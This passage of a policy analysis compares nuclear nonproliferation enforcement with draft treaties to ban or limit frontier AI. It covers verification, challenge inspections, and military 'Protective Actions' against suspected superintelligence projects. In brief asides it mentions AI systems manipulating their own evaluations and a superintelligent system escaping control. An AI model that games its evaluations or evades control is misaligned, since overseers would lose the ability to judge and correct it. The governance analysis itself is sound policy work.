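China was a harder case than South Africa, and the superpowers never acted together against it. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban was to stop or delay a Chinese bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified American documents to reconstruct what followed.

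In April the American military chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of possible measures against China, including sabotage, a naval blockade, air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought open military force was unrealistic if the United States acted alone, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. They thought China might give way quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

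On 17 May Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private discussion of China's programme to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin complained about the NATO missile fleet and would not discuss China. A Pentagon official then drafted a plan that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint air strikes. He thought Moscow would consider it only if Washington dropped or greatly changed the fleet. Kennedy was willing to explore that exchange, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in the fleet.

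Averell Harriman was in Moscow that July to negotiate the test ban. On the 15th, Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev showed no interest in any form of action. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained" and denied that it would threaten the Soviet Union.

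Khrushchev had political reasons to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and some of his colleagues were unhappy about the split. He might have lost his authority in the communist world if he had joined the Americans against another communist country. He also said he could not isolate China while France, an American ally, stayed outside the test ban.

The Johnson administration tried again in 1964 and made no more progress. By then a State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia, and that attacking without Moscow would do serious political damage. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

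Five years later the roles were reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops had been fighting on their border since March 1969. Over lunch on 18 August, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. According to the American record, Davydov suggested that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao Zedong. Stearman replied that Washington would be very concerned and want to stay out of the conflict.

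Nixon had told his advisers four days earlier that a crushing Soviet defeat of China would be against American interests. He wanted better relations with Beijing, partly to put pressure on Moscow. On 5 September the under-secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met in Beijing six days later, and border talks began in October. Davydov may have been speaking without instructions, or Moscow may have wanted the threat to reach Beijing and frighten it into negotiating. But if Moscow was really asking for American consent, Washington refused.

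In both years, the superpower that felt less threatened by China wanted better relations with it. Khrushchev still hoped to repair the communist alliance, and Nixon hoped to gain a partner against Moscow. Each would have sacrificed a lot to solve his rival's problem. The superpowers worked together easily against a West German bomb because the United States could prevent it with little effort and gained little by allowing it. Neither was true of a Chinese bomb. After 1960 China depended on neither superpower, and it was large enough to make a war very destructive. By 1969 it also had hydrogen bombs.

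In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to stop China from building nuclear weapons, even though China was poor and had none yet. Acting together against a great power today would be much harder.

### Restricting others and restricting themselves

The Soviet-American case supports the idea of a joint American and Chinese limit on AI development in third countries. The two countries have similar reasons to want one. If Washington helped its allies build frontier systems, Beijing might supply chips and models to its own partners, and both would end up with more competitors and less influence. They could divide enforcement much as the superpowers did, each using trade and protection to restrain the countries that depend on it. In May 2026, Bessent described the AI dialogue as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which would be roughly this kind of restriction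 on others.

Third countries would want something in return. The NPT offered them peaceful nuclear technology and some confidence that their neighbours would also go without the bomb. An AI agreement could offer access to permitted systems, but governments might doubt that access would make up for permanent dependence on two foreign powers. India refused to sign the NPT partly because it left five countries with privileges that others could not have.

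Relations among the nuclear powers are also less favorable to cooperation than they were in 1968. In *Working with the Adversary*, Timothy McDonnell (2023) called the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim", although he did not expect this to last forever. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that all three countries would still benefit from cooperating, but that their arms race is weakening the old system. If Nuti is right about what brought the superpowers together, a shared fear might matter more than general goodwill. The NPT negotiations followed crises over Berlin and Cuba that brought the superpowers close to war, and the United States and China have not yet had a comparable crisis over AI.

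A ban on frontier AI would also have to bind the two leaders, and the precedent for that is much weaker. The Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 10,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in 1986. The American stockpile shrank from its 1960s peak, but the United States fitted many of its missiles with several warheads each. The superpowers had agreed to protect a shared advantage, while the kind of development monopoly Scher and colleagues propose would require the United States and China to give theirs up. A limit on third countries would be valuable once the two leaders had stopped, because it would keep others from catching up, but until then it would do little about the danger from the systems the leaders were still building.

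The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons, but not the five recognised nuclear powers, to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Neither superpower opened its weapons plants to the agency during the Cold War. Under an AI ban, by contrast, inspectors would have to start with American and Chinese data centres.

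## Unequal enforcement of the nuclear nonproliferation rules

American and Soviet pressure stopped most countries that considered nuclear weapons, but Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built them, and Iran came close. The United States reached a private understanding with Israel, got export rules changed for India, and went to war with Iran.

The law explains part of the difference in treatment. The NPT binds only the states that join it. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons, whereas North Korea and Iran had both joined and promised not to build them.

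| State | Status under the NPT | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Private understanding with the United States, 1969 | Undeclared arsenal |
| India | Never joined | Export limits after 1974, sanctions in 1998, exemption in 2008 | Declared arsenal and civilian nuclear trade |
| Pakistan | Never joined | US aid cut in 1979, restored in 1981, cut again in 1990; sanctions from 1998 to 2001 | Declared arsenal |
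| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | UN sanctions from 2006 | About 60 warheads |
| Iran | Member since 1970 | UN sanctions from 2006, agreement in 2015, attacks from 2025 | No known weapon; enriched uranium that inspectors cannot check |

### The three that stayed outside

By 1969 American officials believed that Israel either had nuclear weapons or could soon assemble them. Some in the Pentagon wanted to hold back Phantom fighter jets until Israel gave assurances, but President Nixon would not use the aircraft as leverage. On 26 September he discussed the matter alone with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. Neither government has published a record of the conversation, but historians have concluded from later documents that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. American inspection visits to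 the Israeli reactor at Dimona ended that year.

India faced heavier penalties. After its 1974 test, Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and in 1978 the US Congress barred nuclear exports to countries unless they allowed inspection of all their nuclear plants. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within three weeks. An American law then required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both. But by July Congress had exempted credit for food exports, because American farmers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan, and President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001.

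In 2005 Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade, largely because his administration wanted India as a counterweight to China. India kept its weapons and agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors. The deal needed the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed in response to India's first nuclear test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter conditions but gave way under American pressure in September 2008.

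American policy towards Pakistan changed several times. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid because Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the ban in 1981, and a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package followed. Under a 1985 law, aid could continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1989, though the intelligence made this increasingly hard to defend. In October 1990, twenty months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush refused to certify and most aid stopped. In 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help for another war in Afghanistan and dropped the sanctions it had imposed over Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests.

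*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, a 2015 article by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, argues that the United States tried to stop both Israel and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. When that failed, Washington pressed them not to test or declare their weapons. This fallback had some value, because a secret arsenal gives neighbours less reason to build their own.

### The two that had joined

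North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon suspected that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul, and negotiated a freeze instead. After that agreement collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Security Council did not punish the withdrawal and imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. By the end of 2017 it had banned most of the country's exports.

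The sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The country had an estimated 20–30 warheads at the start of 2019 and about 60 in January 2026, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Trump zvažoval nečekané ústupky. Kim mu ani nezvedl telefon*. American officials recently considered a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it disarm completely, in return for limits on tests. The Pentagon's January defence strategy had already dropped denuclearisation as a goal, according to a summary of American reporting in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump outreach*.

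China has also become quieter about North Korea's nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping gave Kim Jong Un a state visit in early December 2026, and the official summaries of their last three meetings do not mention denuclearisation, according to Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*. Feng still calls North Korea the only de facto nuclear state that the United States refuses to accommodate.

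Iran stayed in the treaty but hid enrichment work until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Under the 2015 agreement it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. By 2021, three years after the United States left the agreement, Iran was enriching to 60%, fairly close to the roughly 90% that weapons use. In March 2025, American intelligence chiefs told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection duties. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later.

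Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors after the attacks. It later let them visit nearly all the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, said that the uranium inspectors could no longer check might be enough for ten bombs.

The United States and Israel began a wider war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By November it had settled into an American naval blockade. Nakhoul and Irish (2026) reported in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that Trump held off from heavy new bombing partly because Iran might retaliate against energy facilities in the Gulf. On 1 December he said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*.

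### Why the treaty names no penalty

The NPT leaves governments much room to enforce it unequally because it sets no penalty for breaking it. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Barbara Koremenos (2012) contrasts it with the coffee agreements of the 1960s, which set out punishments in great detail. In her random sample of 234 international agreements, a third contained formal punishments, including 47 of the 103 economic agreements but only 8 of the 47 on security. Formal punishments were about 30 percentage points more likely when states had a strong incentive to cheat. States have such an incentive under the NPT, so on her theory the lack of a penalty needs explaining.

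Fourteen agreements in the sample lacked the penalties that Koremenos's statistical model predicted. Their members tended to have less in common politically. On a 100-point scale of democracy, the widest gap between two members averaged 62 points in these agreements and 29 in the others. Koremenos suggests that governments may leave penalties out deliberately so that they can more easily treat a violation by a like-minded government as less serious. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only eight of the fourteen agreements had scores on that scale and another common measure of democracy showed no such pattern. The NPT is her motivating example but is not one of the fourteen.

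Still, her explanation fits some of what happened. The IAEA's statute allows it to report a violator to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea and Iran. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, in one experiment to as much as 77%. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not report the case. Leniency was probably sensible, since the scientists had made only about 0.2 grams and South Korea cooperated with the investigation, but the governments on the board were free to be lenient or harsh.

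### What predicts punishment

Whether a country has broken its legal commitments only loosely predicts how harshly it is punished. The two countries that broke treaty commitments were punished most harshly, but India and Pakistan faced sanctions without having broken the treaty. The United States also bombed Iran but not North Korea, even though Iran had no nuclear weapon and North Korea had tested six.

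Alliance with the United States helped to protect Israel from enforcement, but it also gave the United States its leverage over South Korea and Taiwan. Statistical work by Nicholas Miller of Brown University supports his argument that dependence on the United States led countries not to seek the bomb. He reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so over the following three decades or so. He attributes the decline to an American policy, launched in 1976, of making military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb.

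In a roundtable held by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Julia MacDonald found the case for the importance of sanctions convincing. The drop in new nuclear programmes cannot prove it alone, because the NPT and the Soviet Union's control of its allies also contributed. Countries that depended on the United States also tended to have an American promise of defence, so they may have abstained both because they felt safe and because they feared sanctions.

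The threat of sanctions failed to stop the five countries in the table. Their histories are evidence of how enforcers treat a government that persists, but not of how many others gave up at the first warning.

The ability to retaliate protects some states from attack but not others. Fear that North Korea would retaliate against Seoul helped prevent an attack on it in 1994, years before it tested a nuclear weapon. Iran could threaten Gulf oil, but the United States attacked it anyway. In November, oil exports from the Gulf were still only about 80% of their pre-war level. A finished nuclear weapon seems to protect a state much better. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but no government has tried to disarm a nuclear state by force.

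The enforcer's other interests probably explain unequal enforcement more than any other factor. Pakistan is the best test because American policy towards it changed several times. Pakistan came closer to a bomb over the 1980s, which may partly explain why the United States cut off aid in 1990, but that progress cannot explain why it had resumed aid in 1981. Other interests also explain India's exemption, which came after India had tested nuclear weapons.

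Five cases are too few to measure these influences separately. North Korea's success also surprised most theories of proliferation, as Saunders and colleagues observe.

### Whether unequal enforcement has failed

Critics think this record discredits the rule and gives governments a reason to finish a bomb quickly. North Korea left the treaty, built an arsenal and now receives offers from Washington, while Iran stayed in, stopped short of a weapon and was attacked. Iranian members of parliament have registered ten proposals to leave the NPT, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that one senior member had called withdrawal a "serious national demand". The foreign ministry said in November that the government had not decided to leave. A European official quoted in Khaleej Times'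 *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) thought Iran now had "every incentive" to pursue a secret programme as protection against another attack.

But the years between starting a bomb programme and finishing it can be dangerous for a government, as Iraq, Syria and Iran show. Suppose, for illustration, that a finished bomb is worth 100 to a government, and that being stopped on the way would leave it 300 worse off. Starting is then worthwhile only if the chance of finishing is above 75% (300/400). If enforcers kept up heavy penalties after a successful test, so that the bomb was worth only 50, the necessary chance would rise to about 86% (300/350). Leniency towards finished programmes therefore encourages new ones, but severe treatment of unfinished ones can still deter most governments.

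A country that has already been attacked may need a lower chance of success to justify continuing its pursuit of a bomb. If most of the damage is done, the country risks losing only another 50 by continuing, and a bomb is worth 100 to it, the required chance falls to 33% (50/150). Enforcers can raise it again by offering relief that the country would lose if it continued. Miller (2019) recommended that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, and that Washington put nonproliferation ahead of its other disputes with a country. An enforcer that no longer wants any agreement has given up this leverage.

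On a more favourable reading, the regime has worked well enough. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Around 185 countries have joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, and North Korea is the only one that went on to build them. Most of the others never tried, and enforcement only partly explains why those that tried stopped. Even so, the exemptions for Israel, India and Pakistan did not lead to the general collapse that the critics' argument implies.

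The record so far favours the second reading, though that could change. DW reports that researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks armaments, see more governments turning to nuclear weapons for their defence. Their examples are Finland and Sweden, which have joined NATO but have not started their own weapons programmes. If Iran left the treaty and built a bomb despite two rounds of war, the critics' case would be much stronger.

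### When one failure is too many

The nonproliferation regime counts as a success with nine nuclear states only because the world can survive that many. Advocates of a ban on artificial superintelligence believe that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. By that standard, the nonproliferation regime would have failed the first time a country acquired nuclear weapons despite it.

More than 25 countries besides the five recognised nuclear powers have explored building the bomb. Five of them succeeded, counting South Africa, which later gave up its weapons. That is a success rate of slightly under 20%. If each attempt to break an AI ban independently had a 20% chance of succeeding, enforcers would have about a 51% chance of stopping all of three attempts and an 11% chance of stopping all of ten. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, they would need about a 99% chance of stopping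 each one. The nuclear rate also understates how often determined efforts succeeded, because it includes many countries that gave up after little more than a study.

Enforcers could also limit the danger after a state had built nuclear weapons. Once Israel and Pakistan had done so, Washington could still ask them not to test, and other states could deter them from using the weapons. If the advocates are right about superintelligence, nobody could deter or bargain with a system that had escaped control. An AI agreement could survive violations that its members stopped early, but it could not adopt the nuclear regime's practice of punishing unfinished programmes and accepting finished ones.

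Governments tolerated failures to enforce the nuclear nonproliferation rules, as they had tolerated the League of Nations' failures, because they expected to survive them. Reagan could accept a Pakistani bomb in return for Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union, but he would hardly have accepted an AI that he thought would kill everyone.

Even a frightened government might protect a partner it needed, as France protected Italy in 1935. As long as American presidents needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, they kept certifying that it had no bomb. A government in the same position could certify that a partner's data centre was doing only permitted work.

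## How proposed AI agreements would punish a violator

American presidents certified that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb, and no other government had a say. An AI agreement could give such judgements to a joint body, but its drafters would still have to decide what happens when a member of that body is suspected of a violation. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of November 2025 covers this case in more detail than most.

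The draft bans any training run that takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Any unauthorised run above the limit counts as an attempt to build ASI, so an accuser would not have to prove the developer's intent. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed a similar rule for uranium plants. Such a rule makes violations easier to judge, but a government could also face the heaviest penalties over a system no more dangerous than those already in wide use.

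### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. They could admit other states later, and could let non-members join discussions but not vote. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could overrule the technical body that handled daily work. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly and reflects where power over AI lies. The consensus rule resembles the UN veto, since neither government would be likely to join a body that could outvote it.

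The draft requires any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared data centre. Runs there of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can prevent one by refusing. The Iran snapback also made the restrictive outcome the default when members disagreed, because a veto helped to restore the sanctions.

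Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site where it suspects a violation. Both Council members must approve the inspection, so it cannot go ahead if they disagree. Once they approve it, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host must have approved the individual inspectors, and it does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

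Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their voting rule is almost the opposite of the convention's. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI agreement could copy that rule too, but this might not be enough, since the convention's members requested no challenge inspections in its first 25 years.

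### From complaint to penalty

Under Article XI of the draft, a state that suspects another of a violation must first ask it for an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can investigate and decide whether a violation occurred. It can then require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

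The accused country keeps its vote throughout, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a finding against a country it wanted to protect, as Russia tried to do for Iran.

Article XII allows Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state can take these actions without a vote if it judges that it has credible evidence that someone is building artificial superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to start. The target can be a private group or a state that never joined the agreement.

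Under the draft, a Protective Action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, a government must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or overthrow the target's government, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise misuse, although a Council member that had launched the attack could block a finding against itself.

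| Step | Who decides | Can an accused Council member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a medium-sized training run at a declared site | American and Chinese inspectors together | No, because either side's refusal stops the run |
| Challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Finding of a violation and call for sanctions | Council, by consensus | Yes |
| National sanctions | Each state | No |
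| Protective Action | Any party | No |
| Review of a Protective Action | Council, by consensus | Yes, and so can a Council member that carried it out |

The monitoring is therefore largely collective, but for the most severe punishment, one state enforces the rule alone, with permission the others gave in advance. That permission has some value because, in Thompson's model of sanctions, international approval makes punishing a violator politically easier.

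The legal basis for an attack is less secure. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. They argue that ASI could arrive so quickly that self-defence might have to be pre-emptive. Governments have often rejected such arguments. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had described as self-defence. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties that conflict with it. A member of the AI agreement has arguably consented to such attacks, but an outsider has not.

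### A Chinese or American suspect

Suppose American intelligence finds an undeclared data centre in western China with the computing power of 20,000 H100s, and an informant reports that it is running a 10^26 FLOP training run, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the Chinese run would take about eight weeks, and probably longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

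The United States complains on the first day. Five days later, China answers that the site makes weather forecasts for the armed forces and that foreigners cannot enter it. The United States requests a challenge inspection, and China withholds its consent. Without that consent, the Council cannot send inspectors, find a violation or call for sanctions. The collective procedure is over in about a week, with at least seven weeks of the training run left. It fails because China can block the inspection, whereas the League's problem over Manchuria was that it acted too slowly.

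China's refusal to open the site would still be useful evidence, because a government with nothing to hide would have some reason to open it. Other states might then take the American accusation more seriously. But the refusal would not prove it, because any government would want to keep foreigners out of a real military computing centre.

The United States could impose its own sanctions and ask the other chip-making states to join. Each state would decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough, as League of Nations members did under the 1921 resolutions. China would veto any action by the Security Council. Within a few weeks, the United States would have to either let the training run finish or attack a site in a nuclear-armed country.

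A government's decision to strike a suspected Chinese site would depend on how dangerous it thought the work there was. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is 80% sure the site is doing forbidden work and thinks such work has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. It also expects a strike to remove only half of the danger, because China could start again elsewhere. The strike would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5). If it carried more than a 4% risk of an equally disastrous nuclear war, it would do more harm than good. If the government instead put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, it could accept a war risk of up to 20%. Article XII is therefore a much weaker threat against a great power when governments have only moderate fears about ASI.

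If the suspect were the United States, China would have the same rights under the draft but fewer ways to use them. The other chip-making states could put pressure on Washington, but they depend on its protection and would not start with a vote on the Council. A Chinese strike on American soil would also give NATO's members conflicting obligations. They have promised to help defend the United States, but as parties to the AI agreement they would have promised not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Few of them seem likely to side with China.

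The design works best when the suspect is neither a Council member nor a close partner of one. Two governments could then approve an inspection within days and back the penalties with their combined power. This is roughly how the United States and the Soviet Union restrained smaller states that wanted nuclear weapons.

### Whether the target would hold back

The parties to the draft promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. A target that had been cheating would already have broken the agreement's main promise and would have little reason to keep this one. A target that was innocent, or claimed to be, would argue that the attack had not met the conditions, so the promise did not apply. If both the attacker and the target sat on the Council, neither could get a ruling against the other. The target would therefore probably decide whether to retaliate by weighing what it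 could gain and lose, much as it would without the agreement.

Scher and colleagues' precedents for Protective Actions include the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but Iran still responded to the 2025 strikes by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Iraq and Syria did not strike back when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007, but neither had promised restraint. Iraq was already at war with Iran, and Syria denied that it had been building a reactor.

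The promise might have more effect on third states. A friend of the target could cite it as a reason to stay out of the conflict. A target that wanted to avoid war could also use it to justify its restraint to its domestic audience.

Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They spell out the threat of force, which many arms control treaties leave implicit, because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and want governments to know in advance what would happen. An explicit article also lets them write limits on the use of force, which could restrain a government looking for a pretext. But a violator could expect other states to consider an attack even without the article, so it adds less to deterrence than its wording suggests.

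### The price of leaving

A state could also try to escape punishment by withdrawing. Article XV allows withdrawal on the same ground as the NPT but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the state must permanently disable all its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or send them to a place abroad that the Council approves. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it.

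These terms address Barrett's warning that a treaty must deter withdrawal as well as cheating. The penalty is severe, because a state that obeyed it would lose most of its capacity both to run and to develop AI. Other countries could probably make a small state comply. But a great power leaving to build ASI would be very unlikely to hand over the chips it needed, and the others would again have to decide whether to attack. A departing Council member would also keep its vote during the notice period, including on where the chips should go.

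Scher and colleagues acknowledge that punishing a violator is difficult, noting that sanctions did not bring North Korea back into compliance after it left the NPT. They suggest stronger measures that states could adopt beforehand, such as installing mutual shut-off switches or placing important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

### Majority votes and courts

A related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids the deadlock in the Council. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty's Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other parties elect for two-year terms. No member has a veto, and eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection.

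In the Chinese example, China and Russia could both vote against the inspection, and it would still go ahead if eight of the other thirteen members supported it. But the Council needs ten members present to take a decision, so China could prevent a vote by persuading five others to stay away with it. The inspectors would also need China's approval, as in the two-member design, and China could still refuse to let them in.

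Even so, a majority could formally find that China had broken the treaty, which a council of two could not do without China's consent. Governments that wanted to impose sanctions could then cite that finding as well as an American accusation. The articles on punishment are nearly the same in both drafts, so any use of force would still be left to whichever state was willing. The majority rule would make the treaty somewhat easier to enforce against a great power, but it would also give the United States and China more reason not to sign.

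Other designs would create a joint developer. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy and two co-authors proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately leave aside the rules needed to enforce the moratorium and whether governments would agree to it, so they don't explain how the consortium would deal with a great power that defected.

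*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a joint laboratory and an international tribunal. A tribunal could rule against a great power without its vote, but great powers have defied such rulings before. In 1986 the United States rejected a judgment of the International Court of Justice in favour of Nicaragua, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 China dismissed a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Chinese courts could not make the country's leadership obey an international ruling, because the Communist Party leads the courts too.

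*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that proposals for an international agency or monopoly face some of the obstacles that have long hampered control of atomic energy. One is that states may not accept as much monitoring as the agreement would need. The article suggests that channeling AI development may be more feasible than restricting AI's capabilities.

### Certification backed by trade

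Trade penalties would give countries an option between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose that an international body certify countries that regulate civilian AI to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips and other inputs.

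A country might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate. If so, a state that kept trading with a violator would itself become a target, which resembles Axelrod's rule of punishing those who fail to punish. The MIRI draft has no comparable penalty for a member that takes no action. It only requires members to assist or not impede reasonable measures against outsiders.

One model for enforcing an AI agreement is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. As the Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model for the G7* explains, the task force periodically reviews each member and puts those that fall short on a "grey list" or a "black list". The institute adds that critics find the system burdensome and slow to respond to new crimes, and that parts of it do not transfer easily to AI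 safety. Periodic reviews suit banking law better than AI training, because a training run could be over in two months.

The FATF has also been more lenient towards a great power. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on the blacklist, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the list at the time. Members that traded with Russia had little wish to blacklist it.

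An import ban on China or the United States would be far more expensive than one on Myanmar. As companies use AI in more of their work, a ban on products that rely on it would cover most trade. The certificate covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its armed forces and keep the certificate for everything else. Certification could probably raise standards in most countries, but it would not stop a great power that wanted ASI for military reasons.

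### Proposals from the second half of 2026

Drafters have made little progress on punishment since the MIRI agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) divides earlier proposals into two groups. In the first, a violation leads to sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, as under most other treaties. In the second, members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt development by withholding its key. The paper treats the second arrangement as something to hope for but assumes throughout that it will not be available, and concentrates on when an agreement should end.

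In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who once chaired the FATF's risk group, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that AI is becoming dangerous faster than safeguards can keep up. These signs could include a sharp rise in computing power and more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Governments would have less to argue about in a crisis because they would only need to establish whether a sign had appeared. But many of the signs would be visible first, or only, to the developer. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that governments prefer to comply.

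*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Such a threat might bring China into an agreement, but it would not hold the United States to that agreement afterwards. It would also confirm China's suspicion that the United States wants to dominate AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reports that in September China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" and trying to monopolise computing power.

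Some proposals leave punishment out. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggests quarterly meetings in a neutral country, led by Bessent and He Lifeng, to reduce risks that threaten both sides. Bishop wrote the plan with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and deliberately kept it narrower than a negotiation over how to govern AI. Such talks are easier to agree on because the two governments could start them without settling who would enforce anything.

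In September, the American senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but he did not propose a penalty for breaking it. His model was the nuclear agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no outside enforcer. Each side could inspect the other and withdraw if it was dissatisfied. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

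## Whether two equal powers can hold each other to an AI agreement

Under the 1987 missile treaty that Sanders took as his model, each side kept to the limits partly because it expected the other to build missiles again if it broke them. An AI agreement between the United States and China could rest on the same threat, with each government prepared to resume frontier development if the other cheated. Each would have to punish the other's violations itself, but it could do so without a hegemon or a coalition.

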